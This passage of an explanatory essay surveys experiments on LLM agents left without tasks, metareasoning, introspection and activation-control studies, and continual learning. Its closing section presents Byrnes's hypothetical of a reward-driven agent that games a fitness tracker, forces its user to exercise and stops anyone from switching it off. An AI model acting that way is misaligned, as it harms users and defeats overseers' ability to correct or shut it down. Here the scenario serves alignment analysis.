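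None of the agents came close to supporting itself. The researchers provided a starting balance of $600 and, from 9 May, an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a collection of sami's essays, the first income any of the agents had earned outside an assigned task.

People also opened accounts for the agents, because websites ask for phone numbers and set tests that only humans are meant to pass. They repaired faults, made changes that the agents requested, and kept adding sensors and tools during the experiment. A seventh agent applied changes to the code under human supervision. The six agents could find out that they were part of a project on artificial life, and several discussed it.

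The agents therefore met the 2009 requirement that a system's own activity keep it going only to the extent of the $5 they earned. An agent that ran out of money could also have resumed once somebody paid, just as one of Walter's tortoises with a flat battery could resume once it was recharged. Walter's recharging hutch, if it had worked, would have done more to keep his tortoises running than the earnings did for these agents.

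The main behavioural result is that nearly all the agents' messages on the chat service Discord were reactions in the first weeks, but most were spontaneous later. Masumori and colleagues counted a message as a reaction if a person or another agent had written within the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise.

Between these periods, in late April, Masumori and colleagues rewrote the agents' instructions. OpenClaw's default instructions describe the agent as a personal assistant, encourage it to stay silent when it has nothing to do, and deny it independent goals ("do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking"). The researchers removed all of this and told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. In the transcripts that the agents reread, they also replaced the labels "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other".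 Spontaneous messages then rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate emergent behaviour from the effect of the new wording. Some of the rise presumably came directly from removing the instruction to stay silent.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) supports the view that the wording mattered. In that project, also built on OpenClaw, the researchers saw no comparable autonomy unless the operators had explicitly asked for it. Most actions that looked autonomous involved a person who had noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its email.

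The 15-minute rule can also count unrelated messages as reactions. If other participants sent 200 messages a day at random times, about 88% of an agent's messages would fall within 15 minutes of one of them and count as reactions, even if the agent ignored them all. At 50 messages a day, about 41% would. The agents wrote less overall after the allowance began, so the high share of spontaneous messages in that period may partly reflect a quieter channel, though this does not explain the rise in late April. The rule also doesn't account for older influences. Sami built a small game largely because a stranger had asked for one in a forum comment, and work on it could have looked entirely self-directed an hour later.

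Masumori and colleagues found that the texts the agents wrote on their own became easier to tell apart over the weeks, although their chat messages did not. They interpret this as the agents becoming individuals. But the agents ran on different models and reread different files. Two of them shared a Claude model and two shared a Gemini model. Comparing the agents within each pair would have helped to separate these causes, but the published measure pools all six agents.

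### The prompt that remains

Each of these experiments removed the task but left other text in place, along with something that kept the model going.

| Experiment | What the researchers told the model | What kept it going |
|---|---|---|
| Szeider | Explore, and choose what to explore | An immediate new call after every response |
| Nachkov and colleagues | Be curious, and propose a task | Repeated runs |
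| Cloos and colleagues | You are curious and easily bored | An automatic request not to stop |
| Masumori and colleagues | You are artificial life, with a budget to live on | A heartbeat |

Szeider's system prompt gave the agents a general goal, which was to explore. It also gave them an audience by mentioning the operator who had started the system. In his 2026 talk, however, he summarised the setup as "No task, no goal, no audience" and concluded that whatever emerged came from the model. The Sonnet agents sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run. The Gemini agent that tried to predict itself had learned from the operator that its purpose was to explore without guidance so that people could see what emerged. An Opus agent reflected on how a limited life gains meaning after the operator remarked that he was mortal.

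On the island, much of the model's continued activity depended on a request not to stop. Cloos and colleagues report that the model often ended its turn as if it had finished. Each time, the harness sent the message, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." This repeated request may help explain why the model took up bowling.

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the curiosity file mattered by running five more Claude agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five runs may be too few to detect a moderate effect, but removing the file should have made an obvious difference if it had been the main source of the behaviour. This is the best evidence from the island that the model was not merely acting out a character described to it.

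The five agents still received the automatic request to continue and still had the templates for their memory files. The template for the knowledge file includes advice to label a belief as a hypothesis until it has been tested, and to note what would confirm or refute it. That makes it less surprising that Eko ran experiments and wrote up the results, but the template contains nothing about bowling, mandalas or monuments.

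*Interrupting the Loop* (2026) removed the instructions altogether. It used a base model, which is trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant. The model was given a single opening sentence, such as one about a town with two clocks, and left to write 4,500 tokens with no role, question or request. In nearly all the runs, the software blocked the token that ends a text, so the model had to keep writing. It also needed the opening sentence, as any language model would, so no experiment can show a language model acting with no prompt at all.

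### A tendency of the model or a response to the prompt

These experiments can be read as showing what a model is inclined to do when nobody directs it, or as showing how it responds to a rare and suggestive kind of prompt. Stories about machines that become self-aware and wonder what they are were common long before 2025, and a model trained on them might well produce another when told that it is an autonomous being with no task. *Simulators* argues that a language model continues a text in whatever way fits that text, which gives some support to the second reading.

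The readings are more compatible than they seem. A model can have a tendency that only appears when a prompt brings it out, just as salt is soluble even when it is dry. Behaviour that changed completely when the wording or surroundings changed in ways that should not matter would be evidence against such a tendency. The useful controls therefore change the model while keeping the prompt fixed, or change the prompt or the setting while keeping the model fixed.

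In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) did all of these on a larger scale. They placed ten models in folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing plans. In each run, they told the model "Do what you want." or "You have no assigned task.", or asked it to explore and decide what to do. A run lasted up to 50 turns, and the model could end it earlier. The models were older or smaller than those on the island, and Claude Sonnet 4 was among the strongest of the ten.

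Of the 1,800 runs, 80.3% ended at the limit without a single file written. The models looked at the records in 96.9% of runs, but much of the time they were rereading files. They produced a file or set themselves a task in 18.7% of runs. This figure was 16.0% in a folder with no records to work on, and rose to 86.0% when Kozachek and Srivastava asked for a short summary. So most of these models did not play or philosophise when left without a task. Studies that report only the most striking agents may give a misleading idea of what is typical.

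Results varied far more between models than between settings. Under the open-ended instructions, Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of runs. The models ranked in much the same order with and without records, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. The order was also similar when Kozachek and Srivastava repeated part of the experiment. This favours the first reading, at least for how much a model produces.

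Rewording the instructions gave a more mixed result. Kozachek and Srivastava tried four new sentences with two of the models. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote nothing of substance, but the share of its runs that produced something ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the sentence. In the education folder, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original wording, in none under "Do whatever you would like to do" or a similar sentence, and in all of them under another. An observer who had tried only one of these sentences could have concluded that the model acted independently or that it couldn't act without instructions, depending on the sentence used.

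Comparing the studies raises doubts about the more striking tendencies. In Szeider's runs, Claude Sonnet 4 always made itself the subject, through philosophy once and through self-experiments twice. In the folders of public records, the same model, also without a task, typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. Szeider's agents had little to examine except their own notes, while the agent in the folders had a hospital's staffing plans. The temperature and the tools also differed, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered most, but Claude Sonnet 4 clearly does not examine itself every time it is left without a task.

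OpenAI's models also behaved differently in the two experiments. GPT-5 set itself projects in all three of Szeider's runs, while the GPT-5.5 agents on the island built less than the Claude agents and rested more. The two model versions differ, and GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, whose standing instructions differ from Claude Code's. The comparison between Haiku, Sonnet and Opus is cleaner because all three ran in Claude Code, and it suggests that a stronger model does more with the same freedom.

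The evidence supports a modest form of the first reading. Some models reliably produce more than others without direction, and a capable model in a rich setting can find varied things to do without being described as curious. What a model does, and whether it reports needing instructions, depends heavily on its surroundings and on the exact wording. Such goals are the system's own in the weak sense that applied to Audel, since no person chose the galaxy or the bowling pins.

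No study has tested the signal to continue in the same way. The obvious experiment would run the same agents on the same island with and without the automatic reply, but how a model stops depends on the harness. In Claude Code, a model stops by writing a reply that asks for no further action, so it stops easily and the harness has to prompt it to continue. In the harness that Kozachek and Srivastava used, a model stops only by choosing an action called "finish", and most runs reached the limit without that action. As a result, a model in Claude Code looks as if it has run out of things to do, while a model in the other harness looks tireless even if it is only rereading the same file.

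## Control over one's own thinking, from metareasoning to reasoning models

AI researchers were studying how a program should decide when to stop computing long before language models. In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated a computation as a kind of action. A chess program, for example, has to choose between moving a piece and spending another second analysing a move. The extra second doesn't change the board, so it helps only if it leads to a better move, and it uses up time on the clock. Metareasoning means choosing what to compute and for how long.

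### What a further thought is worth

The value of a computation is the improvement it can be expected to make to the decision, minus its cost. Let b stand for what the program believes now and b′ for what it will believe after computation c. For a single computation,

VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given beliefs b, each maximum is over the available actions, and E averages over what the computation might reveal. The program should run the computation with the highest value, and act once no computation has a positive value.

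Suppose the program can play a safe move worth 5 points or a sacrifice worth 10 if it works and 0 if it fails. It gives the sacrifice a 40% chance, which makes it worth 4 on average, so without further thought it plays the safe move. A search would show whether the sacrifice works. In 40% of cases the program would then switch and get 10, and in the other 60% it would stay with 5, for an average of 7, which is 2 points more than it gets without searching. The program should therefore search if the time this takes is worth less than 2 points, and play the safe move at once if it is worth more. After a search has shown that the sacrifice works, finding out whether it is worth 9 or 11 has no value, because the program would play it either way.

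A program that looks only one computation ahead can stop too early. Suppose the sacrifice is worth 12 points, but only if two separate lines of play both hold up, each with a 40% chance. Checking one line cannot change the decision, because even a good result leaves the sacrifice worth only 4.8 points on average, less than the 5 points from the alternative. Checking both would reveal a winning sacrifice 16% of the time, for an average gain of 0.16 × (12 − 5) = 1.12 points. If each check lowers the score by 0.2 points, and the program makes the second only when the first goes well, checking lowers the score by an average of 0.28 points, which is less than the gain. This is why *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation on the assumption that the program goes on to make the best further computations.

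Working out these values also takes time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, pointed out that the resources a program uses to choose a method are no longer available for carrying it out. Finding the best possible sequence of computations is usually infeasible. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), a program that already reasons well may even do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it reaches the same solution after more computation. In practice, a system needs a rule for when to stop that takes little computation to apply.

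### Whether people control their thoughts

Philosophers disagree about how much control people have over their own thinking. In *Mental Ballistics* (2003), Galen Strawson argued that a person can do little more than create the conditions for thought. Someone with a problem to solve can turn to it and bring a wandering mind back to it, but doesn't choose the thoughts that follow. It is hard to see how anyone could choose a particular thought beforehand, since choosing it would already involve thinking it.

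Defenders of mental action reply that this standard of control is too strict. The philosopher Alfred Mele discusses the task of thinking of seven animals whose names start with "g". Nobody can decide in advance to think "goat", but a person can intentionally bring seven such animals to mind by rejecting "cat" and continuing until there are seven. Wayne Wu argued in 2013 that an action can have automatic features and still be under the agent's control. A person picking up a cup controls the action without choosing the angle of each finger. Strawson could accept most of this description, but he would count only the effort of starting and persisting as action, not the arrival of "goat".

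Thomas Metzinger argues that people have mental autonomy only while they can end a train of thought, whether or not they do so. He concludes that they lack it for much of their conscious lives, because they usually don't notice when their minds wander, and they cannot end a daydream they don't know they are having.

A version of Metzinger's test for machines is whether a system ends a line of reasoning because of how the reasoning is going, or only because something cuts it off. Ashby's homeostat passed a very weak form of this test, since it stopped searching when its needles had settled. A language model might control how long it reasons, what topic it takes up, its internal activity, its notes and its description of itself, its code, or its weights. Control over one of these does not imply control over the others.

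### How long to reason

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of its first one, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it had trained its own, R1. For a preliminary version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with rewards only for a correct final answer and for following a set format. Long reasoning earned no reward of its own, but during training the model's working grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. The model also began to recheck its steps and try other approaches.

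Training like this gives a model something like the rule that metareasoning needs, one that takes little computation and lets the model stop without calculating what another paragraph would be worth. At each point, the model has some probability of producing the marker that ends its reasoning. That probability depends on everything the model has written so far, and training has raised it at points where stopping tended to go with a right answer. The state of the reasoning therefore helps determine when it ends, which is roughly what Metzinger's test requires.

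The rule can be a poor one. Researchers at Tencent reported in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) that an early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, worked out the sum 2 + 3 thirteen times in one answer. A reward like R1-Zero's does little to discourage this because it doesn't penalize longer reasoning. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's trade-off to language models, so that further reasoning has to be useful enough to justify the extra computation.

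Software outside the model can also override it. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues suppressed the end marker when their model tried to stop and added the word "Wait" to its reasoning. The model carried on and sometimes corrected itself. Its score on one contest rose from 50% to 57%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. The more telling result is that one word the model had not written was enough to keep it going. Companies that sell reasoning models also commonly let customers choose a level of effort or a maximum length, so the model, the customer and the company share control over how long the model thinks.

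### Which topic to take up

A model can be good at deciding when to stop thinking and still never choose what to think about. In Headlong, each thought helps determine the next, but most models think only about what somebody gives them. Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) proposes an alternative, based on the observation that a human researcher's brain keeps working between tasks. A forgotten name, a pun or, very occasionally, a brilliant idea comes to mind while the person is doing something else. Gwern guesses that the brain constantly tries out combinations of what it knows and brings only the interesting ones to consciousness.

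The proposed loop would imitate this with a database and two prompts. Software draws two notes from the database at random and asks a model to look for a non-obvious connection between them, such as a shared structure or a revealing contradiction. A model acting as a critic then scores the resulting idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Ideas that score well go into the database, where later draws can pair them with other notes. The loop relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce.

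The system would not soon run out of pairs of notes to combine. A database of 1,000 notes contains 499,500 pairs, and each idea the critic accepts adds about 1,000 more. Gwern also sees little need to search for combinations of three, because two notes that go well together become a single note, which can later be paired with a third.

Nearly all the pairs produce nothing useful, but processing them still costs money. Gwern's rough upper bound, based on the human case, is 20 units of background thinking for each unit of ordinary use, so a company that spent $1 million on answering customers would spend up to $20 million more on daydreaming. It could save money by drawing only notes close to a customer's interests, but the most valuable connections may be between distant subjects. Since few customers would pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight, Gwern expects developers to run expensive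 daydreaming systems mainly to produce training data for small, cheap models. Competitors would find it hard to copy the data by questioning the finished model, because they would not know what to ask.

Gwern wrote the essay to explain why no language model had made a major breakthrough. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so that premise is out of date. But people had already posed those problems, and the argument may still hold for ideas that answer no existing question. It is harder to tell how well current systems produce ideas of that kind.

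The loop would have a model think without being asked, but would give it little control over its thinking. The loop picks each subject at random, and the model has no way to reject a pair or return to an earlier one. Gwern describes stray human thoughts as involuntary too, since people learn what their minds have been working on only when the thought arrives. A system could therefore think continuously and have no more control over its topics than a chatbot has.

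Su (2026), in *Simulating Human Cognition*, proposes a system that learns to choose its own activities. At every heartbeat, a scheduler examines any new input and the agent's internal state, including its unfinished tasks and available computing power, then selects an activity such as planning, criticising recent work or recalling an old problem. If nothing urgent is waiting, it can select a "dream mode", in which the agent ignores outside input, reorganises its memories and replays past events with some details changed. The scheduler is supposed to learn from a log of which choices turned out well, so this would be metareasoning with learned preferences instead of calculated values.

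Su's experiments do not test that idea, because they involve no language-model agent. Su generated 1,800 days of invented hourly activity from hand-written rules for six activities, such as resting, working on a task and imagining the future. A small neural network took three days at a time as input and predicted the next. Over 270 test days, the network's mix of activities was about as varied as the invented one (2.31 bits of entropy against 2.35), and it correctly predicted 78.3% of the hours given to the two rarest activities. Su then added a seventh activity that could occur only around midday on hot, sunny days. In Su's example, the network scheduled it for four in the afternoon. The network learned to imitate a timetable, with some mistakes, but the results give no evidence that an agent would do better work by following one.

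### Noticing a change inside the network

Much human thinking is silent, so it also matters whether a model has any control over its internal processing between tokens. As a network processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could notice a change to these numbers.

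For a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented bread. He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to say yes and identify the concept. It also had to report the injection before the word appeared in its reply, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In one failed trial, a model injected with "ocean" denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials.

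Others have since found the effect in openly available models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large ones. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, worked mainly with the smaller Gemma 3 27B. They also tested a version of it after removing the internal direction that leads the model to refuse requests.

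| Experiment | Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

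The rows are not a ranking, because the studies chose different layers and strengths and scored answers somewhat differently. The last two rows can be compared, and they suggest that training models to deny having thoughts hides much of what they can detect. Training also seems to create the ability to detect thoughts. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 42% of trials, whether or not there was one.

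Models are much worse at identifying the injected thought. When Qwen gave a specific wrong answer, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was Llama's most common mistake too. If the models could partly read the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models sense that something is off and then make up what it was. They compare this to an influential 1977 account by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued that people invent plausible explanations for their own behaviour. The answers to the control questions are also a reason for some caution. At one setting, injection led Qwen to agree in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

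Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, go further and doubt that the models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a separate answer, the models still could not tell the two kinds of interference apart. A mechanism that responds to any abnormal activations would produce the same reports. The mechanism that Macar and colleagues traced in Gemma is compatible with this explanation. Many different features respond to a disturbance, and together they switch off others that would otherwise make the model answer "no".

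Wording also affects the results. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection lowered Llama-70B's accuracy at detecting an injection from 75.2% to 37.9%, while similar information helped a Qwen model. The experiments show that some reports depend on a model's internal state and not only on its text, but they give little reason to trust a model's account of what it was thinking.

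### Changing what happens inside the network

Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states as well as notice them. He asked them to write out a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The aquarium pattern in their activations grew stronger, even though the written sentence stayed the same. It was weaker when he told them not to think about aquariums, but usually still above its normal level. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded by the last layer, so it was not just a tendency to write the word. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as instructing the models to do it. The LessWrong post *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports similar results for other models.

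Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 25 open models in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026). Nearly all could adjust how strongly they represented a concept when told to think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4. Many could also hold it for part of a sentence, most reliably the end, but none could confine it to a particular layer. A small Llama model from 2024 scored best overall, so this ability does not simply grow with intelligence. One model could keep a concept active while factoring polynomials without making more errors, although the effect faded as the problems became harder.

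Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of patterns inside Claude. Each is linked to a word and can be active without Claude writing that word. Anthropic says nobody designed these patterns. The unwritten thoughts about aquariums could plausibly be held in them.

These results show that models can follow instructions about their internal states. They don't establish whether models can also steer those states toward a goal, because an instruction to think about aquariums already contains the word. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) removed that cue by adapting neurofeedback, in which people watch a signal from their own brains and learn to change it, sometimes down to the activity of a single neuron. After each turn,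 the model received a score computed from its activations and had to raise or lower it.

When the models could write freely, one of them moved its own score by 24 points on a scale on which ordinary sentences spanned about 100. It moved other models' scores by similar amounts when it wrote sentences for them to read, so it had evidently learned which sentences raised the score, which requires no access to its own activations. Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence, so that only the model's internal processing of it could differ. Seven of ten models showed no control, and the other three separated "up" from "down" by at most 2 points. All ten were fairly small, and larger models may do better. On present evidence, though, models are far better at calling up a thought that somebody names than at working out for themselves how to reach an internal state.

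### Notes, code and weights

An agent can change its notes much more easily than its activations. OpenLife's sami, for example, rewrote its own description. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) discuss Generative Agents, simulated townspeople that sometimes draw conclusions about themselves from recent events. A townsperson might conclude that it has become interested in academic research, and its later plans then reflect this.

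Liu and van der Schaar distinguish agents that direct their own learning from agents whose learning follows a routine that people wrote. In STaR, a training method close to the second type, the model attempts problems and software trains it on the attempts that reached the right answer, but the model does not choose which problems come next. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, chooses its next challenge based on the skills it has already stored, and it did better than a version that followed a curriculum written by experts. But Voyager still learns every skill by the same fixed procedure and cannot decide that the procedure is bad.

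Some coding agents can change such procedures. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), an agent edited the code of its own harness, and software tested each new version on programming tasks. Over many rounds, the share of tasks solved on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50% with the model's weights unchanged. A fixed outer program kept the scores and decided which versions to develop further, so the agent could not change the criteria for selecting its revisions.

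No widely used chatbot can change its own weights during a conversation. In a few experimental systems, the model influences its weights to some extent by writing examples for its own further training. Its designers still decide how the training uses those examples.

### Whose control is it?

Apart from the activation experiments, nearly all of this control works through text. A model writes a plan, a description of itself, or a reminder to check a step again, and then reads what it wrote. One can object that the control lies in the text rather than in the model. Developers can write Claude's side of a conversation and Claude will continue from it, and the added "Wait" worked although the model had not written it. If a model would follow the same sentence from anyone, it seems to matter little whether the model wrote it.

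However, models can sometimes distinguish their own words from words inserted into their output. Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the activation pattern for "bread" while Claude was reading the original sentence, Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only after the forced answer, did not have this effect. So the model was comparing the word with some trace of what it had been about to say. An agent that reads a plan from a file at the start of a new session has no such trace to check.

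People can be fooled in much the same way. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and handed them the one they had rejected. In most cases the volunteers did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they were now holding. If a failure like this showed that Claude's answers were never its own, it would show the same about the volunteers' preferences.

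A better test of control is what caused the text to be written. If an error in step four makes a model more likely to write "let me check that", the state of its own reasoning controls what it does next through that sentence. If software inserts "Wait" every time the model tries to stop, the software is in control, even though the text may be identical. Liu and van der Schaar similarly count reflection that people programmed into an agent as the agent's own if the agent makes the decisions during learning. By this standard, a reasoning model controls when it stops, within limits that others set, while the random draw controls the topics in Gwern's loop. Su's scheduler is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether the scheduler counts as part of the agent.

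A model can also depart from what it wrote, as the Gemini agent did when its self-prediction failed. Such a departure is not control by itself. It would have been control if the agent had departed from its plan because the plan no longer served some purpose, but there was no evidence of this in that run.

People differ from reasoning models less than one might expect. If Strawson is right, people do not choose their next thought either. They arrange conditions under which useful thoughts are likely to come, and a model that writes itself a plan and then reads it is literally doing this. People's purposes persist when they are not reading about them, whereas between calls a model has only its weights and any saved text. But people are often worse at stopping. In a 1987 study, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear, and they kept thinking of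 it. A reasoning model stops thinking when it produces its end marker, provided the software lets it, though it cannot start again until something calls it.

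## Learning while running, and what it would change for alignment, 2025 and 2026

A person who studies a subject for a year thinks about it differently afterwards, without looking anything up, but a language model with fixed weights can only read what it or someone else has written down. The agents on the simulated island got better at building towers through their notes, while the underlying model stayed the same. Some of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning (RL) think this is the difference that matters, and that a system whose weights kept changing in use would be far more capable. It might also be harder to align with what its developers intend.

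### The case for learning in use

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predicted that a new generation of agents would become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience instead of from human text. Such an agent would have one long stream of actions and observations rather than a series of short conversations. Its rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as costs, exam results or a user's heart rate.

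Both have since started companies. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to build systems that learn by trial and error without imitating people, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They explained why in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that Sutton had been talking to about investment.

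Their main reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains so many other agents. An agent can therefore only roughly approximate the world, and however much training it has had, it must keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet.

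The interviewers objected that some self-driving cars learned mostly in simulators. Javed replied that engineers had to correct the simulator whenever real roads differed from it, and that he wants the agent to make those corrections itself. The interviewers also pointed out that chatbots already remember facts about their users. Javed accepts that context can hold some of what a system learns, but thinks the weights have to change too. He counts Cursor Tab, a code-completion system whose developers update it every couple of hours, as continual learning. But its updates pool data from many programmers, so one programmer who wants to teach it something unusual has to compete with all the others.

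Cursor pools the data because of a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If software adjusts a whole network to fit one new example, the change can damage what the network already knew. In the simplest form of training, each weight wᵢ changes by

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αgᵢ

where gᵢ measures how much the error depends on that weight, and α is a step size that all the weights share. Sutton wants each weight to have its own step size αᵢ, which the system also learns. Weights that carry established knowledge would then hardly move, and the new example would change only a few others.

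He would combine this with continual backprop, a method that regularly gives a few of a network's units new random weights so that it has fresh units to learn with. Sutton and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained ordinary networks on thousands of small image-sorting tasks in a row, and accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the two-thousandth. Continual backprop prevented this decline. However, the experiment was about networks losing the ability to learn, which is a different problem from forgetting what they know. Sutton's claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" is a forecast about the two methods together. Javed adds that the methods could not simply be added to an existing language model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start of its training.

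### Could notes do the same job?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies RL agents modelled on the brain, thinks that notes and long contexts are no substitute for changing weights. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) imagines a language model trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

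His reason is that the subject's concepts depend on one another, so that nobody can understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication. A language model has a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and within one pass the later layers cannot send anything back to the earlier ones. If the subject takes more steps to understand than there are layers, the model's first token will not reflect any understanding. Byrnes argues that writing notes does not help, because the notes are about the same unfamiliar concepts and the next pass has to make sense of them from scratch. A student with the same books would also be lost at first, but her brain would change over the following weeks. Even if she could send her notes back to her earlier self, that earlier self would still need those weeks to understand them.

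Byrnes makes a related point with the example of a language-model-style network that watches an RL program learn the game Breakout over a million rounds and learns to predict its moves. Once its weights are frozen, the network may play as well as the program did at some stage. Byrnes does not expect it to keep improving as the program would, because the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it.

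Readers made some strong replies to Byrnes. One pointed out that every token a model writes carries results from its last layer back to its first. A well-chosen sentence about matrices could therefore give the next pass a finished idea to start from, and the stored results for that sentence would work much like changed weights. RL might teach a model to write explanations that suit it well. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that probably none is good enough to convey eigenvectors in a single pass. Another reader trained a small network to imitate an algorithm that learns which slot machine pays best. The imitation covered only 50 steps, but the network kept learning until step 100. This is at least a small counterexample, but 100 steps is far fewer than a million rounds of Breakout, and Byrnes had already allowed that models can imitate a few steps of learning.

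Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it, so he relied on indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, models struggle with unusual private code, and mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. He wrote this in March 2026, and AI systems have since solved famous open problems. Evidently, a system with fixed weights can go much further beyond its training data than his examples suggest. His central claim could still be true, because a new proof can combine ideas that the model learned in training. To refute it, a system would have to develop something like a new branch of mathematics, with each concept building on earlier ones that exist only in its notes.

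Byrnes had already changed part of his position as coding agents improved. He used to say that language models would plateau, but by early 2026 he had withdrawn the word because a system can keep improving within a narrow domain, as chess engines do. He said he would not have predicted how much the agents could do and did not know whether the remaining gaps would close soon. He still expected that inventing concepts and building on them for years would take a different kind of algorithm.

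A less dramatic alternative is for developers to add the missing kinds of learning to language models one at a time. In *Real AGI*, Herd (2024) counts at least four kinds in people, including memory for particular events, gradual changes in general knowledge, and learning from reward. He thought that language-model agents then had "one and a fraction" of them. Herd expects the rest to be fairly easy to add, compared with creating the language model, because they can rely mostly on abilities the model already has. For example, software could periodically train the model's weights on what the agent has done, or on its users' reactions.

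If Herd is right, it would be hard to say when such an agent became a different kind of system. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI designs to species with common ancestors. It argues that a future general AI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning too, so it would still be related to today's models. How closely depends on how much of the language model its builders keep.

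### Why a self-taught AI might have different motives

How much they keep also matters for safety. A language model learns to continue human text, so by default it does roughly what people in its training text would do. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that this gives developers a starting point close to ordinary human values, from which they can adjust the model to be honest and helpful. A system that learned entirely from its own rewards would not have that starting point.

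Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, explains the difference with the example of a man called Ahmed standing in a queue for ice cream. From watching him, an RL agent with no social instincts learns only that queues lead to ice cream. It does not learn that it ought to queue, so it will push in if that works better. Most people feel some pull to do as others do, because human brains find fitting in rewarding for its own sake. A pretrained language model also tends to queue, but it does so because its training turns the text it observes directly into the text it writes.

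To keep their agents under control, Silver and Sutton proposed that the user name a goal, such as getting fitter, and that a neural network turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct the reward over time. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also earn reward by forcing its user to exercise and stopping anyone from turning it off.

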